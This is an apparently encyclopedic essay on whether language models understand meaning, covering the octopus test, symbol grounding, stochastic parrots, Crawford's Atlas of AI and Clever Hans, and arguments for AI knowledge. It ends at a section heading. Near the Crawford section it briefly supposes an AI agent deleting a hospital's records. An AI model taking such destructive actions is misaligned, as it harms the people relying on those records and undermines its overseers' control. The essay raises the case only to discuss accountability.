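
The Chinese Room argument applies to every computer program. A narrower argument concerns only what a system can learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They allow that a machine might learn meaning from something else, such as text together with photographs, so their conclusion may not apply to a system trained on different data.

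### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define "meaning" as a relation between form and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what a speaker uses the expression to convey. They define understanding an expression as working out i from e.

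Someone in a stuffy office who calls out "Open the window!" wants a listener to open a particular window. In another room, the same words would refer to a different window. Bender and Koller therefore distinguish the speaker's intent from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across its uses. A listener starts from the conventional meaning and uses knowledge of the speaker and the situation to guess the intent. Sometimes the two differ greatly. If someone reports that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realize that "Napoleon" stands for a pose with one hand inside the coat.

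Intents lie outside language, and conventional meanings connect words to things outside language. A collection of text contains only the expressions. On this view, trying to learn meaning from text alone is like trying to learn French from a phrase book with no English column.

The absence of meanings from a text does not by itself show that nobody could infer them, because people often work out things that their data do not contain. In 1846, for example, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where Neptune must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Whether anyone could infer meanings from a text depends on how much evidence of them it contains.

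Some critics reject the definition instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 paper in which Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, but text contains a lot of information about how these words relate to others. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that symbols may get their meanings from other symbols.

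One reply is that meaning consists mostly of relations among words. This is plausible for "prime number", which one can define completely with other words about numbers. It is less plausible for "left" and "right". If someone swapped these two words in every text ever written, the pattern of relations among words would be the same except for the exchanged labels, and a reader who knew only the texts could not tell which hand was which. Bender and Koller can also say that the reply changes the subject, since they asked how a system could learn the links between words and things outside language.

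### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. It also notices that some words occur in similar contexts and may be interchangeable. But it has never seen the things A and B write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects.

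One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A in B's place. At first this works because A and B mostly exchanged small talk about their days, and a reply to small talk only has to fit what came before.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages of that kind with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because A takes the words to mean what B would have meant by them.

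Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. A useful answer requires connecting the words with actual sticks and bears and working out a new use for the sticks, so a stock reply would not help. Bender and Koller argue that O would fail here, and that A would notice the deception if A survived.

They also tried similar prompts on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they had it continue a story about a man with some sticks and a bear behind him, it produced suggestions to punch the bear and run to the store, or to place the sticks over his head. It completed "Three plus five equals" five times and never gave eight. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning one that only learns to predict text.

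That prediction soon failed. GPT-3, released in 2020, also learned only by predicting text. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

*To Dissect an Octopus* argues that such results miss the point, because the story is an illustration and not a test. Bender said much the same when the paper came out, explaining that the story was there to show what is missing from O's input. A model may have been trained on published advice about bears, whereas B would have to invent something. This is a fair defence, but it also makes GPT-2's failures weak evidence. GPT-2 was trained to predict how web pages continue, and a story in which someone gives terrible advice about a bear is quite a plausible thing to find on one.

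Bender and Koller also expected O to fail because people keep forming new intents, which they thought would require O to memorize infinitely many replies. But a learner that finds a general rule does not need to memorize every case, as the program EQUATION shows with falling objects. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn such rules from text.

Bender and Koller seem unsure how much experiments could show. They discuss systems that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated sentences. If these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If defenders of the argument always answer this way, no performance could count against it. On an ability-based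 account of understanding, the argument would then no longer be about understanding.

### The Chinese dictionary

The idea that words need a connection to the world is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, and looking those up leads to still more, without end. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps not impossible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages under similar conditions by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way.

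Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols. Harnad proposed an answer that starts with the senses. A horse casts a pattern on the retina, and an internal copy of that pattern lets an animal or machine compare one horse with another. A second kind of representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" names whatever has those features. Once some words are grounded this way, descriptions that use them can give meaning to other words. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the phrase "a horse with stripes".

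Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought that neural networks might help to solve the problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts his argument with Searle's, which also applies to neural networks. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a similar difficulty arises for a network that learns only from text. Such a network derives its lists of numbers for "horse" from the words that appear around "horse" in text, without any contact with horses.

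Not every word needs its own link to the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that the endless search through the dictionary stops if the reader already knows enough of the defining words, and asks how few would be enough. Someone blind from birth, for example, can learn a good deal about colours from what other people say, a point Hauser raised against Dretske. So the fact that O has never seen a bear does not settle the matter. But O might still need some grounding, since blind people can touch and hear things and have been talking with others about a shared world since infancy.

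*To Dissect an Octopus* extends the idea with a second story about O. Suppose that O has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but does not know what any of these words refer to. It follows the cable ashore and asks A to show it a light colour, a dark one, a warm one and so on. After this short lesson it can pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. *To Dissect an Octopus* concludes that O learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land. In the conference discussion of the paper, Bender accepted that a small "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle teach a great deal.

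Some experiments suggest that real models learn structure of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that text-only models arrange colour words internally in a way that matches how people perceive the colours. In a 2022 study, Patel and Pavlick described simple grids to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of direction words such as "north" and "left". GPT-3 could then use direction words that were not among the examples. This still worked when the researchers rotated the whole grid, shifting all the directions together, but not when they assigned the words to directions at random. The examples apparently helped because GPT-3 had already learned how the directions relate to one another.

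This is the most effective reply to Bender and Koller, because it accepts their definition of meaning. *Understanding AI* (2024) says that texts about the world "somehow mirror the world", and a learner can pick up much of the world's structure from them. Text alone may still not show how some words, such as "left" and "right", connect to the world, but a few examples could then supply the connection. Bender and Koller would be right that text is not enough, but a learner could still get most of the way to knowing what words mean from text.

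For some subjects, text may supply even the last step. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has seen all the Java programs on GitHub but never the results of running one. They say it could not work out what a program does. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return. A test might state that a function called "double" should return 8 when its input is 4. Bender and Koller agreed that such tests provide some grounding, but thought a developer would have to equip the model to recognize them. *To Dissect an Octopus* replies that this may be unnecessary, because a model that has to predict the next token after "double(4) should equal" is already being trained to work out what the function does. The same is true of sums, since text contains both the question and the answer. It is not true of physical objects such as coconuts,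 which text can only describe.

### Stochastic parrots and their readers

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper is mainly about the risks of ever larger language models, such as the prejudices that models absorb from text on the internet. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and they describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, using information about how likely they are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning". Unlike a real parrot, a stochastic parrot can produce new sentences, but it doesn't mean anything by them.

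The paper also argues that the coherence of a model's sentences is "in the eye of the beholder". Readers normally interpret a text by picturing who wrote it, what that person believes and what they and the writer both take for granted. They do the same with a model's output, although on this view it has no author with anything to convey.

Bender still holds this view. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls AI a parlor trick. Bender argues that readers understand a text by asking what the author must have been trying to convey by choosing those words, not by simply unpacking meanings contained in the words. Readers therefore have to "imagine a mind behind the text", and they do this by reflex, even if there is no mind there. Bender had already described AI as a "con" in a 2025 book written with Alex Hanna.

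Bender's main historical example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realize the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked to talk with it in private. Bender accepts that today's chatbots are more complex, but holds that they too only manipulate the forms of language, and that their conversational style and use of "I" strengthen the illusion that they understand.

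Bender therefore objects to much of the language people ordinarily use to describe AI. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that these systems do not really answer questions or make mistakes. They recommend describing what people use a system for, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

ELIZA shows that people's impression of being understood is poor evidence of understanding. It does not show that understanding is always absent, since people interpret a friend's letter with the same habits. Some successes also do not depend on a reader's interpretation, such as when a model writes a program that passes its tests. Bender could reply that a program is also form, and that running it requires no understanding. That may be true, but something other than the reader's imagination has to explain why the model wrote a program that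 works.

People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having met him or visited it, because they belong to a community that has long used these names. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that the words language models produce may get their reference from this community in much the same way. If they are right, "Andromeda" in a model's output refers to the galaxy, whatever the reader imagines.

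This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a word refers only if its user has had direct contact with the thing, which is roughly what Dretske's account requires. It is less effective against Bender, because a recorded announcement that the train to Vienna is late refers to Vienna even though the loudspeaker understands nothing. One could argue that a person who borrows a name must at least intend to use it as others do, but that again raises the question of whether models have intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* distinguishes linguistic meaning from communication, which people often confuse. A model's output can have linguistic meaning because it follows the patterns of a real language, but the model would also need intentions of its own to communicate something.

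### Models that see and act

Developers now train the leading language models not only on text but also on images, people's judgments of the models' answers, and the results of the models' own attempts at tasks. Bender and Koller's main argument was about systems that only learn to predict text, so it may still be correct, but it does not apply to many current models. They said in 2020 that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. Their examples included photographs, and conversations with signs of whether a listener had understood, such as eye movements.

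Bender and Koller imagine a model that has seen large amounts of English text and many photographs, but nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that the test is unfair because the training never linked the word "dog" to any dogs, and they say that this is their point. Developers now provide that link by training models on images together with text about them, and such models can answer questions about photographs.

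What feedback from people adds is less clear. When people choose the better of two answers, they show which one came closer to what they wanted, so the choice carries some information about their intents. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that this training mainly controls a model's output and changes its grasp of meaning little. Schüle notes that earlier GPT models had similar abilities before developers added it, but acknowledges that other philosophers disagree.

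Models that act also get feedback from the world. A model that deletes a file and then cannot open it has a kind of evidence about what "delete" means that O never had. But *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this evidence mostly reaches the model as more text, and changes the model's weights only if developers later train on records of what happened. The paper also notes that a model's actions can't hurt it, at least not in the way a bear can hurt A.

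Defenders of the argument have several responses to models of this kind. One is Searle's, which *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes as the claim that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". A camera turns the sight of a horse into numbers, which are just more symbols to the man in Searle's Chinese room. But this objection applies to all computers, so Bender and Koller cannot use it without giving up their view that photographs could help. It may also rule out understanding in humans, since the brain receives only a pattern of nerve signals from the eye.

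Harnad's standard is easier to apply. He warned in 1990 that attaching sensors to a symbol system would not be enough, because the hard part is picking out the things that the symbols refer to. Researchers can test whether a model does that. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad held that ChatGPT still lacked a direct sensory and physical connection between its words and the world. He suggested that it does so well without one partly because of regularities in language that emerge only in very large amounts of text. A model that reliably tells horses from mules in new photographs meets part of Harnad's standard, but it has less of the physical connection unless it also controls something like a robot.

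A defender can also reply that captioned photographs connect words to things, while Bender and Koller defined meaning as a connection between words and what speakers intend. They cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and babies learning English came to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin after short sessions with a speaker but not after watching one on a screen. Young children learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing and both know it. On this view, a model trained on millions of captioned photographs is more like the children who watched television.

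These studies show how children learn, which may not be the only way to learn. Children also hear far less language than a model is trained on, so they may need help that a model does not. A model that works with people on long tasks also gets repeated evidence of what they meant, such as when a user rejects its work and explains what was wrong. As of 2026, though, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* identified no study that had tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

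## Crawford's claim that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent

Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, studies the social and political effects of AI. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), she argues that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She examines what people need to build AI systems, including mines, power stations, data and a great deal of human work.

The book won the Society for the History of Technology's Sally Hacker Prize in 2022, and the phrase spread well beyond the book. The interviewer in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an In These Times interview with Bender and Hanna, uses it as a running joke. Crawford's claim is broader than a denial that AI systems understand anything, which is how the phrase sounds when quoted on its own. Much of the claim has little to do with understanding.

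### What Crawford means

Crawford says AI is not artificial because it depends on physical things and people's work, although the industry presents it as weightless code in "the cloud". She told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that AI comes from the Earth's crust, from human bodies at work, and from everything people make, say and photograph. In the book, she visits Silver Peak, a Nevada town of about 125 people beside an underground lake of lithium brine. The mine pumps the brine to the surface and leaves it in ponds to evaporate. Manufacturers use the lithium in batteries for phones, laptops and cars, and in backup power for data centres.

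When Crawford says AI is "not intelligent", she means that AI systems cannot discern anything without extensive training on large datasets, or without rules and rewards that someone has defined in advance. She told MIT Technology Review that they perform "statistical analysis at scale" and have as many problems as their data. She thinks the field mistakenly assumed from the start that computers are like human brains and will grow up if people train them like children. In her view, human intelligence depends on having a body, relationships and a wider environment.

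Crawford also uses "AI" in an unusually wide sense. She calls the techniques "machine learning" and keeps "AI" for the whole industry, including its politics, labour, culture and capital. An industry depends on materials and workers, and it would be odd to ask whether it understands Chinese. Whether a trained network understands Chinese is a separate question about a small part of what Crawford calls AI.

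### Clever Hans

*Atlas of AI* opens with the story of a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Germany, taught Hans to count by holding his leg, showing him a number and tapping the hoof that many times. Later he added a board that gave each letter its own number of taps. After two years Hans seemed able to add, subtract, spell, name the day of the week and even work out which number minus nine leaves three.

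By 1904 Hans was internationally famous, and the German board of education appointed a commission to investigate. Its members included a zoologist, a cavalry officer and a circus manager. Hans kept answering correctly even when von Osten was absent, and the commission found no trickery. But the psychologist Carl Stumpf and his assistant Oskar Pfungst noticed that Hans rarely succeeded when the questioner stood far away or did not know the answer.

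Pfungst worked out why. If someone asked for two plus three, Hans started tapping. Around the fifth tap, the questioner's posture, breathing and expression changed slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners generally didn't know they were giving him a signal.

Machine-learning researchers tell this story as a warning that a system may have learned something other than what its answers suggest. BERT, for example, did well on a test of reasoning by relying on words such as "not". Hans failed when a change in conditions removed the cue but left the arithmetic the same. More questions of the usual kind would not have exposed him, since he got those right.

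Crawford accepts this moral and adds another. Hans was communicating with another species, performing in public and showing great patience, but people did not count any of this as intelligence because they were looking for sums and spelling. She sees two myths in the story. One is that enough training can give a nonhuman system a humanlike mind. The other is that intelligence is a natural quantity, independent of culture and politics. She points out that people have used the concept of intelligence to justify slavery and eugenics.

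Crawford's broad notion of intelligence is hard to reconcile with her flat denial that AI has any. If people were too narrow in looking only for arithmetic and spelling in the horse Clever Hans, they might also be too narrow in refusing to count anything a machine does. And if what counts as intelligence depends on culture and politics, then the claim that AI is not intelligent depends on them too, not only on facts about machines. Crawford could reply that Hans had a body and relationships, which computers lack. That may be a good reason, but it relies on a view about what intelligence requires, and her examples of Hans and the lithium mine are not evidence for that view.

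### Minerals, training and statistics

Crawford's facts about AI's material basis are well supported, although many of them concern computing in general and some concern cars. She reports that a smartphone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium and a Tesla Model S about 138 pounds, as much as roughly 7,000 phones. She also cites an estimate that Tesla accounts for half of the world's consumption of lithium hydroxide, a compound used in batteries. In a later interview with Renewable Matter, she cited a paper's estimate that data centres account for 1–1.3% of global electricity demand and that their consumption is growing by 20–40% a year. Those figures are more relevant to AI, but they cover data centres used for every purpose.

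None of this settles whether a network understands anything, because a human brain is also made of matter, uses energy and depends on other people's work for its food.

Critics of the phrase also object to Crawford's use of "artificial". Conversational Leadership's *AI is neither artificial nor intelligent* points out that the word literally means made by humans, which AI clearly is. Crawford uses it in this sense herself when she mentions an "artificial lake" of toxic waste in Inner Mongolia. Her point would be clearer, though less memorable, if she said that AI is material.

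Crawford's remark about training also applies to people. A radiologist needs years of schooling to recognize a tumour on a scan, but that doesn't mean radiologists can't recognize tumours. Language models may learn differently, but how a system acquired an ability is a separate question from whether it has the ability, unless understanding requires the right kind of history, as some philosophers think.

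Crawford's description of AI as statistical analysis comes closer to a reason for denying that it understands, but leaves open what the analysis produces. Suppose a statistician assumes that the distance an object falls is some number k times the square of the time, and estimates k from data. The invented fall of 19.3 metres in 2 seconds gives k = 19.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 4.8. For 2.5 seconds, which was not in the data, the formula then gives 4.8 × 6.25 = 30 metres. This very simple statistical method produces a rule that calculates new cases, as the program EQUATION does, while LOOK-UP only returns recorded ones. However, the statistician had to supply the form of the rule. Calling a network statistical does not establish whether it can find such a rule by itself, which has to be tested by experiment.

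Crawford's political claim is that AI mostly serves existing powerful interests, because building it at scale takes so much capital. She calls AI "a registry of power". This could be true whether or not AI is intelligent or understands anything. A government that wants to watch its citizens, for example, benefits when its cameras recognize faces well. The criticism is still a reason to be careful about calling AI intelligent. Crawford argues that describing AI as more rational than any human expert encourages people to trust it with decisions about health, education and criminal justice.

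### How much does hidden labour explain?

Crawford describes pieceworkers who earn very little for small online tasks so that AI systems can "seem more intelligent than they are". If people supply the intelligence, the machine may not need any, just as Hans could answer without knowing arithmetic while someone who knew the answer stood in front of him.

How much human labour explains an AI system's performance depends on when people do the work. Crawford told Renewable Matter that some low-paid workers have posed as AI chatbots. In those cases a person accounts for the whole performance. More often the work comes earlier, when people label images, write example answers or rate a model's output. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that tens of thousands of people provide such ratings. Crawford told TIME that hidden labour has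 grown with generative AI.

The workers who prepare data for AI have also changed. The journalist Karen Hao says in KGOU's *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao* (2026) that this is now one of the fastest-growing kinds of job in the United States. She says college graduates, lawyers, doctors and scientists increasingly do it, many after AI-driven layoffs in their own fields. This makes the labour explanation more plausible for professional subjects, because a lawyer who corrects a model's legal answers contributes much more than someone who marks which photographs contain a bus.

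Some scholars go further and credit the workers with all of the knowledge. Bianet's interview with Neda Atanasoski, a scholar of feminist science and technology studies, starts from Matteo Pasquinelli's idea that the knowledge in the machine is that of "the collective worker", and Atanasoski agrees. She and Kalindi Vora use the term "surrogate effect" for the belief that a technology performs skilled tasks on its own when in fact it depends on people.

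Pfungst's approach suggests testing a language model by taking the people away. Anyone can download a small model and run it on a computer with no internet connection, and it will still answer questions. The people who rated its answers during training are therefore more like former teachers than like Hans's questioners. A professor's marking helps explain why a former law student gives good advice, but the former student still knows the law. Similarly, the raters' work explains how a model got its abilities without showing that it lacks them.

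Only the user is still present when a model answers. Farrell and colleagues note that people draw on their own knowledge and ingenuity to get useful information out of a model. A user who already knows the answer may give it away in the question, or keep rejecting wrong answers until the right one appears. This is the closest parallel to Clever Hans in ordinary use. To rule it out, someone who does not know the answer should ask the question once, and someone else should mark the reply.

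### Large models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, takes a related view, crediting everyone whose writing went into the training text. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as "cultural technologies" that help people access what others already know. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from person to person, as writing, printing and sound recording did.

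Farrell and colleagues develop this view by arguing that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people who rated the model's answers. They also compare large models to markets. A price sums up a vast amount of information about what producers can supply and what buyers want, and people can use it without understanding the economy. A language model similarly produces an imperfect summary of what people have written, which others can rearrange and put to new uses.

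Shalizi's version is the most uncompromising. A language model estimates how probable different pieces of text are, and telling it to act as an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that follows a description of an agent. Shalizi concludes that it has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and no goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. He writes that worrying about such a model becoming an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues.

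Shalizi and Crawford both prefer an older name for the field, "complex information processing", which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in 1956. That January, Newell and Simon had written a program to prove theorems in logic but had no computer available, so they ran it on people. They gave cards to some graduate students, Simon's wife and his three children, who were nine, eleven and thirteen. Each card held either the rules for one part of the program or contents of its memory. Each person followed their card whenever another part of the program called on them, and the group proved the theorems.

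This was a real version of Searle's room, with several people in it. The nine-year-old did not need to follow the proof, because Newell and Simon had put their own knowledge of logic on the cards. Nobody wrote out a language model's rules, so Farrell and colleagues have to credit a much larger and more scattered group of people. Using the older name would not settle the dispute either, because Newell and Simon chose it to cover learning, problem solving and pattern recognition, which are among the abilities in question.

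The main argument for treating models as unlike people is about innovation. Children try things out and revise their ideas when the results surprise them. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, explains that language models don't learn directly from contact with the physical world in this way. On this view, they can pass on discoveries but are poor at making them. Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new when they have to, that adults are less good at it, and that large models are "terrible".

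### Objections to the cultural technology view

People also get most of their knowledge from others. Someone who has read widely about the French Revolution may know a lot about it without having discovered any of it. So even if language models never discovered anything, it would not follow that they know nothing.

The comparison with markets also makes it harder to say whose knowledge a model contains. A price can reflect facts known to thousands of people, even if none of them knows all the facts. Similarly, if a model combines a remark from a chemistry paper with one from a farming manual and solves a problem that neither writer had considered, each writer knew only part of the solution. The source of the parts is not a reason to deny that the model knows the whole solution, so anyone who holds that nobody knows it until a person reads it needs a different reason.

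The claim that models do not innovate has also become hard to defend, at least in mathematics, where they have proved results that no person had written down. Defenders can reply that mathematics does not require experiments, and that Gopnik's main concern is how children discover causes in a changing physical world. That reply is reasonable, but those who make it give up the broader claim in *Imitation versus Innovation* that language models "are not innovators themselves".

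Shalizi's argument has a similar problem. It relies on models being trained to imitate text, but developers now also reward them for correct answers. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can deliberately train a model away from the patterns in that text, and that human feedback already does this to some extent. The card catalogue is therefore a better comparison for a model that has only been pretrained than for current products.

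Farrell and colleagues also write that models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier to detect true statements from a model's internal activity. Their result is some evidence against this claim, although they did not show that the model uses the information when it answers.

Other scholars accept that language models are a cultural technology but question the sharp line between agents and tools. Farrell describes the work of Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who think of a model as playing roles. In twenty questions, a person chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A model answering the questions need not have chosen anything. Each answer rules out some of the possible objects, and the model settles on one only at the end. Its answers can be consistent even though there was never a fact about which object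 it had in mind.

The example is a good reason not to assume that a model has a definite belief behind everything it says. It is weaker evidence about facts that a model states the same way in every role. Shanahan does not currently find it very useful to say that language models have beliefs, except casually, but allows that this could change as they come to act in the world.

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day learn about the world as people do. But they wrote in 2025 that such systems were still very far from human abilities, and that simply making large models bigger would not turn them into agents. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Farrell and Shalizi likewise call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

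### Crawford in 2025 and 2026

Crawford has continued to study technology mainly as a matter of power. Crawford and the artist Vladan Joler created *Calculating Empires*, a mural about technology and power since 1500. It won a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, according to Crawford's website.

Crawford's description of AI has changed little as the systems have developed. *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she spoke about AI agents at a technology conference in Barcelona in March 2026. She said they are "completely different" from human intelligence and called them "statistical probability at scale". But she also described them as systems that follow tasks in complex environments, and said that people should ask what agents are doing and how to keep track of it. She wants a clear chain of accountability, so that the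 designer of an agent, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it cannot each blame the others when something goes wrong.

These concerns apply whether or not agents understand what they do. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, someone must be held accountable either way. An agent could also be very different from a human and still understand things. On an ability-based account, understanding depends on how well an agent handles the tasks and environments that Crawford mentions.

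## The case that AI systems know and understand

Anyone who has used a language model for long has probably said that it understood a question or knew an answer. Some philosophers think such remarks are literally true. Others accept them only with qualifications. They think models have a limited kind of knowledge, or understand some subjects and rely on shortcuts in others.

### Starting from what the systems do

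In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the boldest view, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires, plans and knowledge. They set consciousness aside, partly because they doubt that the word refers to any single thing.

Their argument starts with an observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and correctly answers that it is Paris. It also makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes. Cappelen and Dever then add some links between mental abilities:

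- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and so has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

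Someone who accepts the observation and all the links has to accept the whole package.

Cappelen and Dever treat the links as evidence rather than as true by definition, unlike functionalists, who hold that having a belief consists in being in a state that plays the right role in producing behavior. For Cappelen and Dever, good answers are evidence of knowledge, much as standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence of murder. An innocent person could end up in that position, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting them. They think the Chinese Room and the octopus story likewise show only that a system could answer well without understanding. A critic must still say what the man in the room lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too. Searle's appeal to the causal powers of the brain is too vague to do this.

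Suppose Adam asks the model Claude for the capital of Spain and it says Madrid. Adam agrees that Claude has answered his question but denies that it knows the capital. Cappelen and Dever reply that people constantly find out what others know by asking them, and that if Claude lacks knowledge, its right answers look like an unexplained fluke. The second point is too quick, because a calculator's right answers are not flukes either, and its circuits explain them without any mention of knowledge. Adam needs a comparable explanation of Claude's answers.

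Critics also question the starting observation, since people may only be imagining that ChatGPT understands them. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without. They would put the accuracy at well over 99%, because people hardly ever think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a neighbour has none. ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, is a possible counterexample, but they say that it never fooled people for long. They mention a vice-president who typed messages to it without knowing it was a program, and who called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences. But *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block 1995) describes a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum in which five of ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human. The judges knew little about computers, and people have since spent much longer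 with chatbots, so the contest does not refute Cappelen and Dever, but it suggests that their figure is too high for machines built to talk.

### Two replies to critics

Many arguments against AI minds have the same form. The critic names something that language models lack and says that nothing can have a mind without it. Cappelen and Dever call this the Game of Lacks. They sometimes reply that the missing thing is unnecessary, especially if some people lack it too, and sometimes that the model has it after all. They also turn the argument around. If a detective has a signed confession from Smith, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun, the detective may reasonably conclude that Smith owned one. Similarly, if understanding requires grounding and ChatGPT clearly understands, then ChatGPT has grounding. This works only if the evidence of understanding is stronger than the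 evidence against grounding, so they also answer particular objections in more detail.

Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Cappelen and Dever call this ability an "insane standard" for being able to talk about something. Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can be completely wrong about who the logician Gödel was and still refer to him. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think that language models can borrow a word's reference from the people who use the word, a view in the tradition known as externalism. On this view, the training text would connect ChatGPT to Paris.

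Borrowed reference alone does not show understanding, as the example of the station loudspeaker shows. Cappelen and Dever's argument is distinctive because it treats ChatGPT's ability to talk about Paris as a known fact that a theory of reference should try to explain, rather than something a theory must first prove. There is no agreed theory of how human words refer to things, but nobody concludes from this that people cannot talk about Paris. Cappelen and Dever add that a few readers' reactions to a strange story about an octopus count for little against billions of real conversations.

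The number of conversations in which AI systems seem to understand matters less than proponents suggest, because billions of people can share an illusion, such as that the sun moves across the sky. Bender thinks that readers imagine a mind behind any fluent text, so she also expects people to have this impression. The impression therefore cannot settle which side is right.

Another objection is that language models cannot know anything because they have no justification for what they say. If a user tells ChatGPT the colour of a car and later asks what colour it is, ChatGPT's evidence is plainly what the user said. It is harder to say what evidence ChatGPT has that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training text told it so, because a network at the start of training understands no English and so nobody can tell it anything. Trained models also know things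 that the text did not contain and reject some of its claims.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's tendency to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence available to the model. People can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say what rule it breaks. Long exposure to the language has trained their feeling for it, and that feeling is good evidence. A model's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" might be evidence of the same kind, or even a way of perceiving the world that people do not have. Cappelen and Dever allow that the differences between how people and models are trained might matter.

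A speaker's feeling that a sentence is grammatical is likely to be right, because speakers' habits both train that feeling and largely determine what counts as grammatical. A model's inclinations about facts seem to differ in an important way, since people's habits of writing about Mongolia do not determine what its capital is. A process reliabilist, who judges beliefs by how often the process behind them produces true ones, could still count the model's beliefs as justified on subjects where its inclinations usually lead to the truth. That would include Mongolia's capital but might not include the birthday of a minor poet, even if the model stated both with the same confidence.

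### The standard for people

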